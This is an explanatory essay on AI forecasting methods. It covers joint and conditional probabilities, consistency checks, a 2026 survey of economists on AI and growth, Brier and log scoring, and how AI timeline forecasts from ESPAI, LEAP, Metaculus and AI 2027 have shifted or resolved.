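With a simulation, forecasters don't have to estimate conditional probabilities one by one. The AI Futures model's inputs include how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments and how fast new ideas become harder to find. Each run uses one random draw of all the inputs to calculate when AI automates coding, when it automates the rest of AI research, and when it reaches superintelligence. To get a joint probability, the modelers count the runs in which every event happens and divide by the total number of runs.

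In model runs from December 2025 that used Eli Lifland's inputs, superintelligence followed the automated coder within one year 26% of the time and within three years 43% of the time. Lifland adjusted these figures to 30% and 60% to account for things the model leaves out, such as the automation of chip production. His median forecast at the time gave the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2032. Multiplying 50% by 30% would give a 15% chance that the coder arrives by then and superintelligence follows within a year, but only if the 30% still applies when the coder arrives that early.

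A simulation can show whether that's true. These invented counts fit the same two probabilities:

| | Superintelligence within a year | Not within a year | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder by mid-2032 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Coder later | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| All runs | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Here the joint probability is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. Fast takeoffs are twice as common after an early coder as after a late one, perhaps because the same rapid improvement causes both. But fast takeoffs could instead be more common after a late coder, since it might have much more computing power available.

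Even when modelers draw every input independently, the events can be correlated, because they depend on some of the same inputs. The inputs may also be correlated with one another, and then the modelers have to decide how strongly. The software and robot example shows how much this choice can matter. In each run, the computer draws two numbers from a bell curve, one for each event. The first event happens if its number is among the lowest 40% of possible draws, and the second if its number is among the lowest 30%. Only the correlation between the two numbers changes:

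| Correlation between the two draws | Both events happen |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5% |
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 1 | 30% |

The separate probabilities are 40% and 30% in every row, so a reader can't detect a bad assumption about correlation by checking them. More runs don't help either, because they only make the estimate more precise under the same assumption. Modelers should report the joint result under several correlations, or at least say which inputs they drew independently.

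After the simulation, Lifland moved his timeline for the coder later than the model's and forecast a faster takeoff. The original runs still reflect the old probabilities, so counting them doesn't give the joint probability under his adjusted views. He would have to change the inputs and run the model again, or give some runs more weight than others until the totals match his forecasts.

### Checking that the numbers fit together

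*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI forecasters gave coherent answers to related questions. It measured each failure by the risk-free profit a bettor could make from it. Small differences can be noise, so the paper set a threshold at about the level of giving two parties a combined 110% chance of winning the same election.

More coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities. But when Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies, it became more coherent only on the checks they had optimized for, and it didn't become more accurate. Coherence is therefore a sign of good forecasting, but a forecaster can be coherent without being good. For example, someone who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no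 question and to its opposite passes the first check below without knowing anything about the subject.

These checks use the 40% for software projects, the 30% for the robot and the 18% for both:

1. **Opposites.** An event and its opposite add up to 100%, so the chance of no such robot by 2030 is 70%.
2. **Rewording.** Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.
3. **Dates.** The probability never falls for a later target year.
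4. **Consequences.** If one event guarantees another, it can't be the more likely of the two. AI that can complete month-long software projects can presumably complete week-long ones too, so those get at least 40%.
5. **Both events.** The joint probability lies between 0% and 30% here. In general, it is at least the sum minus 100% and at most the smaller probability.
6. **Either event.** The chance of at least one event is the sum minus the joint probability, or 40% + 30% − 18% = 52%.
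7. **Both orders.** Starting with either event gives the same product. The robot has a 45% chance if AI can do the software projects, and the software projects have a 60% chance if the robot exists, so 40% × 45% = 30% × 60% = 18%.
8. **With and without.** The conditional answers average out to the original forecast. The robot has a 45% chance with the software projects and 20% without them, so (40% × 45%) + (60% × 20%) = 30%.
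9. **Complete sets.** Scenarios that cover every case without overlapping add up to 100%. Here they are both events (18%), only the software projects (22%), only the robot (12%) and neither (48%).

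## Combining scenario probabilities with forecasts of their consequences

AI's effect on the economy depends on how fast AI improves and how the economy uses it. A forecast of "2.5% growth" alone does not separate the two. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about each separately, so readers can combine the answers and check whether they are consistent.

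### What the survey asked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They made three kinds of forecast:

- **Scenario probabilities:** the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.
- **Conditional forecasts:** figures for the US economy in 2030 and 2050 if each scenario comes true.
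- **Unconditional forecasts:** the same figures with everything taken into account, including doubts about AI.

The scenarios are essentially those from LEAP's 2025 survey. This time, respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to be an expert panel's most common choice, so their answers are probabilities rather than the vote shares that caused confusion in the earlier survey.

"Growth in 2050" below means the average yearly growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, from 2045 to 2049. "Growth in 2030" means the same average from 2025 to 2029.

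### Averaging over the scenarios

The law of total probability says that an event's overall chance is the average of its chances in the different scenarios, with each scenario weighted by its own probability. The same rule works for the average of a quantity such as growth:

overall average = sum over all scenarios of (chance of the scenario × average if it happens)

Here are the economists' answers for 2050:

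| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Median growth forecast | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Product | 0.77% | 1.33% | 0.49% |

The products add up to about 2.6%, close to the economists' median unconditional forecast of 2.5%. Rapid progress raises the total by only 0.15 points, because it has a 14% probability and its growth forecast is roughly one point above the other two scenarios' average of about 2.4%.

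The other groups' numbers don't all fit this well:

| Growth in 2050 | Weighted average of the scenarios | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The AI experts' gap of 0.7 points needn't be a mistake, because the rule holds exactly only for averages and these growth figures are medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to growth of 2% and a 40% chance to growth of 8%. Her average is 4.4% but her median is 2%. The AI experts' forecasts include many high outcomes, with the middle half of their answers for rapid progress ranging from 3.1% to 10%. The calculation also combines average probabilities with medians that, like LEAP's, may come from different people.

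Only a check of each person's answers can show inconsistency. Karger and colleagues tested whether each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether their conditional forecasts were compatible with their unconditional ones. They asked people whose answers failed either test to revise them, and removed some of the forecasts that stayed inconsistent. The growth results for 2050 include 64 of the 69 economists and 286 of the 401 members of the public. These steps changed the economists' medians little. Their median forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their unconditional median stayed at 2.5%.

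A reader who disagrees with the economists about how fast AI will progress can keep the economists' growth forecast for each scenario and change the scenario probabilities. With a 10% chance of slow progress, 40% of moderate and 50% of rapid, growth in 2050 comes to about 3.1%. Even a 100% chance of rapid progress gives only 3.5%. Anyone who expects AI to bring growth of 10% or 20% a year must therefore disagree with the median economist's growth forecasts, or have a much more extreme AI scenario in mind.

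### The chance of rapid progress and a much smaller workforce

The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in early 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55.0%, and their 10th percentile is 45.5%, meaning a one-in-ten chance of something lower. The product rule gives the probability of both events:

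chance of rapid progress and participation below 45.5% = 14% × 10% = 1.4%

This looks more precise than it is, because the 45.5% is the median of 60 economists' individual 10th percentiles for the rapid scenario. The middle half of their answers ran from 40.0% to 55.0%. An economist who answered 55.0% must give participation below 45.5% less than a 10% chance, probably much less, and one who answered 40.0% must give it more than 10%.

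Karger and colleagues also combined the answers by fitting a curve to each economist's forecasts and averaging the curves. The resulting distribution for the rapid scenario has about 14% of its probability below 45%, so the joint probability becomes 14% × 14%, or about 2%. The average is higher because it depends on how pessimistic the pessimistic economists are.

In this pooled distribution, an economist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance counts twice as much as one who gives it 10%. That sounds arbitrary, but it is the right weighting for a joint probability, as two invented economists show:

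| | Rapid progress | Participation below 45.5%, if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Economist B | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Simple average | 14% | 12.5% | 2.2% |

Multiplying the first two averages gives 1.75%, which is too low because A thinks rapid progress is more likely and also expects it to be worse for participation. Weighting their middle answers in the ratio 20 to 8 gives 15.7%, and multiplying that by 14% gives the correct figure of 2.2%.

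The 1.4% assumes that one typical economist holds both the average view of how likely rapid progress is and the median view of its worst case, and that people can judge a one-in-ten outcome 25 years ahead. It also depends on the paper's weighting, which counts North American and senior economists more because too few of them took part. Without the weights, the median for participation in 2050 under rapid progress would be 58.0% instead of 55.0%. "Between 1% and 2%" is a fair way to report the joint probability, as long as nobody treats that range as a guarantee.

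The total chance of participation below 45% also includes cases without rapid AI progress. The economists' pooled unconditional distribution puts this total at just under 4%. About half of that comes from the rapid scenario, which is a large share for a scenario with a 14% chance.

### What the economists disagree about

Tom Cunningham, who reviewed forecasts of AI and growth in 2025, concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of the forecasts into parts. As in the LEAP data, one split separates each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. The other separates uncertainty about which scenario happens from uncertainty about what happens within it. Together they give four parts:

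| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 79% | 57% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16% | 40% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario happens | 5% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario happens | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The typical economist is very unsure of her own forecast for growth in 2030, and this uncertainty accounts for most of the variance. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, 98% of which is about what growth would be within a given scenario.

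It would be easy to conclude that economists agree about AI, but they don't. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than about 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For rapid progress, the middle half ran from 7% to 20%. The last row of the table is tiny for a different reason, which is visible in the formula behind it:

disagreement about the scenario = (difference in average growth between scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities given to rapid progress

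The economists expect growth in 2030 to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. An economist who raises her probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20% therefore raises her growth forecast by 0.13 points. If they all expected a difference of about seven points, with the same probabilities and the same spread within each scenario, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally large. The finding therefore partly reflects the economists' expectation that AI will have modest effects on growth even if it progresses rapidly.

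An invented example in the paper's appendix shows this. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of 2% or a little more. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth in each scenario makes up only 3%.

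The method also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because people gave a full range of outcomes only for rapid progress and for their unconditional forecasts. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about the economy. A rough check suggests that this doesn't overturn the result for 2030. The middle half of answers about the probability of slow progress spans 43 percentage points. Expected growth is 0.6 points higher under moderate progress than under slow progress, so moving 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate raises expected growth by 43% × 0.6, or about 0.26 points. That is less than the spread of growth forecasts within either scenario, where the middle half spans 0.7 to 0.8 points.

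The 2050 result is less reliable because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2050, and the method again counts this as disagreement about economics. Disagreement within scenarios rises from 12% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 to 40% for 2050, and some of that increase may reflect disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have pictured different mixtures of abilities within a scenario, since each one combines research, software, robots and more. They think the effect was limited, because those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

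Some people's answers couldn't be used in the calculation because they implied a negative variance. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points for growth in that case. This contributes at least 40% × 3² = 3.6 to her overall variance. If her unconditional forecast has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, her overall variance is 1.5² = 2.25, so the other scenarios would have to contribute a negative amount, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues dropped such answers. They report in the main text that this removed 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, but their appendix lists 6% to 16%. For the general public, the share removed was as high as 42%.

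The economists and AI experts gave rapid progress similar chances, 14% and 16%. But their median forecasts for growth in 2050 under rapid progress were 3.5% and 5.3%, so they also differ more about the effects of AI than about its speed. The paper acknowledges that the survey may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme views, and Cunningham could still be right about them.

### Reporting a conditional result

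InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), an article for financial advisers, correctly introduces the rapid scenario as an assumption, then reports 3.5% growth, 55% participation and about 10 million fewer workers because of AI. But it omits the scenario's 14% probability. The only scenario probability it reports from the survey is 61% for "moderate or rapid" progress, so a hurried reader could easily mistake 61% for the probability of the 10 million drop. The headline, by contrast, is based on the unconditional forecasts and omits the larger changes the economists expect in one of the scenarios.

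The abstract that Karger and colleagues published with the National Bureau of Economic Research also gives the results for rapid progress without the 14% probability. Its growth figure is "around 4%" because it combines economists' forecasts with those of AI experts, which could confuse readers who have seen 3.5% elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, does better by putting the 14% in the same sentence as the scenario's effects.

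A journalist can report both the scenario's probability and the forecast of its consequences in two sentences: "Economists see a 14% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. If it happens, their median forecast is that 55% of American adults will be in the labor force in 2050, compared with 58% in their overall forecast."

The comparison with 58% matters as much as the 14%. Participation is about 62% today, and the economists expect it to fall even if AI progress is slow, partly because the population is aging. Comparing 55% only with today's 62% makes the whole decline look like a result of AI.

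### What happens if AI progress is rapid, and what AI causes

A conditional forecast describes the world in which a scenario comes true, and that world may differ from others for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. An extreme invented case, in which AI has no effect on growth whatsoever, makes this clear:

| | Stable world | World of wars and trade disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% |
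| Growth, whatever AI does | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 25% | 5% |

In this example, rapid progress is a sign of a stable world, because stability makes it easier to build chips and data centers. If progress is rapid, the chance that the world is stable rises to 12.5/15, or 83%, and expected growth is 2.7%. If progress isn't rapid, expected growth is 1.9%. A perfectly coherent forecaster would report this 0.8-point gap even though AI caused none of it.

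The figure of 10 million comes from comparing the economists' median forecasts for participation in 2050, which are 59.2% under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. Applied to about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, the gap of 4.2 points is roughly 11 million people, which the paper rounds to 10 million. Karger and colleagues say in a footnote that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in more than AI, so the gap does not cleanly isolate the effect of AI.

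The abstract calls these people "lost jobs", but participation also falls when people choose to stop working, so not all of them necessarily lost a job. One economist in the survey wrote that fast progress might make people so wealthy that they prefer leisure. The median economist expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points, and some respondents thought rapid progress would eventually make such a policy inevitable. A forecast of 55% participation may therefore reflect a mix of people whom AI replaced, people who retired early on their investments and people who live on a government payment. "About 10 million fewer people in the labor force than under slow progress" is accurate regardless of why they are out of it.

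A forecaster who wants a causal estimate has to ask for one, as the survey did for policies. Respondents had to estimate each policy's effect in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The median economist expected a retraining program to raise participation in 2030 by 1 point if AI progress is rapid. The equivalent question about AI would hold wars, population and laws fixed and ask how participation would change if only AI's capabilities were different.

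## Checking forecasts against outcomes and revisions

Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, another gave it 10%, and 2028 ends without it. The first forecaster had assigned a 40% chance to this outcome and the second 90%, so the outcome favors the second by 2.25 to 1.

A reader who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now split her trust 69% to 31% in favor of the second. If she had trusted the first three times as much as the second, she should still favor the first, by 4 to 3. To compare forecasters over many questions, people add up each forecaster's scores.

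### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The two most common scoring rules both give penalty points, so a lower score is better:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

| Forecast | Brier, no arrival | Brier, arrival | Logarithmic, no arrival | Logarithmic, arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
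| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

If the milestone doesn't arrive, the two forecasts' logarithmic scores differ by 0.81, the natural logarithm of 2.25, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome. Adding these differences over many questions is therefore equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 60% and says 60% can expect a Brier score of 60% × 0.16 + 40% × 0.36 = 0.24. She can expect 0.40 if she exaggerates to 100% and 0.25 if she hedges to 50%.

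Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near 0% and 100%. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.9998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A 0% forecast for an event that happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which makes the forecaster's average score infinite regardless of their other forecasts.

Always answering "50%" gives a Brier score of 0.25, a useful baseline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels were 60% for cyberattacks, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI autonomy. OpenAI raised all three levels, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the baseline, but three questions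 are far too few to judge the forecasters.

A fixed deadline also treats near misses harshly. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the example of an event that comes on July 14 when the question asked about July 7. A forecaster who gave it a high probability gets a bad score, even though she was nearly right. Scoring her whole curve, or at least several target years, makes this less of a problem. Suppose the milestone in the opening example arrives in January 2029, and both forecasters also gave probabilities for later years:

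| By the end of | First forecaster | Her Brier score | Second forecaster | Her Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (not arrived) | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2029 (arrived) | 80% | 0.04 | 15% | 0.72 |
| 2030 (arrived) | 90% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.14 | | 0.46 |

The first forecaster loses badly on 2028 alone but wins easily over the three years.

### Why ten AI questions may be only two tests

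If the opening example were repeated on ten unrelated questions, the ratios would multiply to 2.25¹⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. But if all ten questions depended on whether AI progress slowed in 2027, the other nine results would add little to the first, and the combined ratio would stay near 2.25 to 1.

A standard formula estimates how many independent tests a set of equally correlated questions is worth:

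independent tests = number of questions / (1 + (number of questions − 1) × correlation)

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 between their forecast errors are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent tests. AI benchmarks are likely to be correlated in this way. Epoch AI notes that scores for mathematics and computer use rise and fall with scores for coding and AI research, perhaps because one general capability drives them all.

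### How the 2022 tournament turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity, with 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of them were about AI benchmarks or competitions, and both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

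| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Their product favors the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the four results are independent tests. If fast progress in language models explains all four, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of about 3 to 1.

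Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

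Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving trends. Combining forecasts helped a lot, but even the group medians didn't beat the formula that continued the trend. Anyone who publishes a near-term forecast should therefore show what extending the trend would predict, so readers can see what the forecaster's judgment added.

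### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's forecasters have done no better on AI so far. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon, a METR measure, that any model would reach by the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that AI completes with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

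On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast. The experts' median will also be too low if the record rises by about another 10% before the end of December. In October, Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year seemed on track, though he gave no newer measurement.

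The panel was further off on a coding benchmark. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

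GPT-5.2 got this score on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems keep changing, so later models could score lower on newer ones, but the question will still resolve at 33% or higher because the best score counts. Todd reports 53% for the end of 2025 without naming the difficulty level or the set of problems, so his figure may not measure the same thing, though both figures are far above 14%.

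Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was also too low. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed did much better on the same benchmark, and their forecasts for 2025 weren't all too low:

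| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
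| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Most respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030. This group, which already believed in fast progress, made benchmark forecasts that were close to the outcomes, while LEAP's broader panel underestimated progress. The survey respondents' accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that they are better forecasters in general, since they overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three.

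### *AI 2027* and the researchers' milestones

*AI 2027* mostly erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 events would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives August 2027 to about the end of 2028.

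Even this scenario was too cautious about how much the largest AI company would earn. According to Todd, it has that company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

If a recent result holds up, the researchers surveyed in ESPAI predicted at least one milestone much too late. In December 2024, their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that carries a million-dollar prize for each solution. Mathematicians haven't confirmed the proof, and Todd says that could take years. He also counts hundreds of other important problems that AI had solved by October, but the evidence for those is largely OpenAI's own claims.

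A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of arrival in 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a median almost 30 years away implies about a 4% chance of arrival in the first 21 months. If the proof is correct, the researchers were probably wrong rather than unlucky, but a single 4% event isn't enough to be sure.

Some other milestones are hard to score because nobody agreed on a test. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the researchers gave at least a 50% chance to AI reaching each of three milestones by 2028: building a payment website from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a language model, and writing a song that people can't tell from a popular musician's new one. Today's coding systems can probably do the first two. Whether AI has reached the third depends on which musician it has to imitate, who listens, and how many listeners it has to fool.

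### Mostly too slow, and what that implies

Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue have mostly been too low, especially those of superforecasters and the public. Todd found that the main exception was AI company leaders, whose predictions for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months to come true.

Some of the pattern comes from checking forecasts early. LEAP's questions about 2026 stay open until the end of the year, and a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong in May, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. A list of results compiled in October will therefore contain too many underestimates. The mathematics Olympiad question has the same problem because it asked in which year AI would succeed, so it could resolve in 2025 only if AI succeeded that year. The forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and their results were more mixed.

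Long-range forecasts may also be too late, but how far they should move depends on how much of the wait is determined by the speed of AI progress. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AGI in 24 years, then learns that AI is improving 1.5 times as fast as she assumed. If the whole wait depends on that speed, it shrinks to 16 years, and her date moves from 2050 to 2042. If half of the wait depends on something else, such as learning on the job, only the other 12 years shrink, to 8. The total wait is then 20 years, and her date moves to 2046.

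Many forecasters disagree about how much of the wait for AGI depends on benchmark progress. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, have very different timelines partly because Erdil considers benchmarks a poor guide to how close AGI is. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but weren't more accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

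Among participants in the 2022 tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Accuracy so far therefore doesn't show whose long-range views to trust, although FRI compared views about catastrophes, not dates for AGI.

A question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists will resolve in 2030. A post by FRI and Rose Hadshar gives the probabilities as 9% for experts in the field (only five of them) and 1% for superforecasters. If Bostrom says so by then, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, which both groups consider far more likely, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 99/91, or about 1.09 to 1, so readers will learn almost nothing about which group was right.

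### Why a survey's date moves

Most long-range forecasts won't resolve for decades, so readers often look at how they change. A new median may mean that people changed their minds, but it can also come from different respondents, a different question or the passing of time. The ESPAI dates for HLMI show three of these:

| Answers collected | Publication venues | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | Years away |
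|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, probably because of rounding.)

The median forecast wait fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those years are elapsed time, and the other 19 come from the median date moving earlier. The passage of time alone can't explain that move, because a median normally moves later when years go by without the milestone.

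Changes in wording can't explain much of it either. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says its questions were nearly identical to those from 2022, and almost all also matched those from 2016.

The sample changed in 2023, when AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six. Suppose half of the 2023 respondents came from the four new venues, and those from the original two still said 2060. To bring the simple average to 2047, respondents from the new venues would have to say 2034, which is 26 years earlier than colleagues in much the same field. A gap that large is hard to believe, so most of the shift must be a real change of opinion. Recalculating the 2023 date from the original two venues alone would be a better check.

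Portfolio reports that the latest round probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so anyone who quotes the 2042 date should say when the researchers gave it.

### Asking the same people again

Surveying the same people again avoids the sampling problem. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their old answers. These 49 answered an identically worded question about HLMI both times, and their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

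About three and a half years had passed. If the yearly chance were constant, that alone would have moved the date to about 2065. The other 11 years could reflect growing doubt or random variation, because the change wasn't statistically significant in such a small group. The 49 people may also not be representative of the original 352. But dropouts can't have caused the shift, because the same 49 people gave both dates.

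The team also asked 289 new researchers when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Their date was 2060, and the 2016 survey gives 2058 when analyzed in the same way. The new group's milestone was easier and should come sooner, so opinion may have shifted slightly toward later dates even though the two results are nearly equal.

Forecasts for separate milestones can also change by different amounts. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the forecast date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level AI barely changed.

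LEAP has a larger matched group of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in 2025 and again nine months later. They forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the ten-level scale that puts electricity at Level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases come from forecasters changing their minds, since the same people answered the same question with less time left before 2040.

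Most of the changes were small, though. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. In a group of 264, about 40 people moved up and 29 moved down. It is correct to say that experts have raised their expectations, but that summary omits how many lowered theirs.

### Metaculus and the passing of time

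In October 2025, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was October 2027. By late July 2026, it had moved ten months later, to August 2028, but the time remaining until the median date had grown only from 24 months to 25. If forecasters had given the milestone the same constant yearly chance at both dates, nine months without it would have moved the median to about July 2028. Nearly all of the delay could therefore come from time passing, even if nobody became more skeptical.

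According to Hadshar, the median for this milestone was also 2028 at the end of October 2022, while the median for Metaculus's harder question about general AI was 2040. By July 2026, the median for the harder question had moved to October 2032. Forecasters now expect the harder system about four years after the easier one, instead of about 12. Anyone can join or leave Metaculus, so some of this change may come from new forecasters.

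Hadshar's post also shows how a new question can change a forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey over the next few months, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey set a higher bar than a statement by Bostrom, because it defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace all human labor or transform the world just as profoundly. It also went to more people and offered no reward for accuracy. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT, which came out in the meantime, made superforecasters more doubtful about AGI.

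### Judging a revision

For any fixed target year, a forecaster's expected revisions should cancel out, as they did in the conditional tree. If a group's probability keeps moving in the same direction, its members may be reacting too slowly to the evidence. ESPAI's date has moved earlier in all three rounds, but if both directions were equally likely, three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time. The first move was also only one year.

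By this standard, Daniel Kokotajlo's changes look less embarrassing than some newspapers suggested. His forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026, as they might for anyone who follows the evidence. The size of the latest move is harder to judge because it rests mainly on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing. Lifland and colleagues report that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. They calculate that the part of this acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose benchmark predictions were still running early as recently as July. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying the debate needs far more and better evidence.

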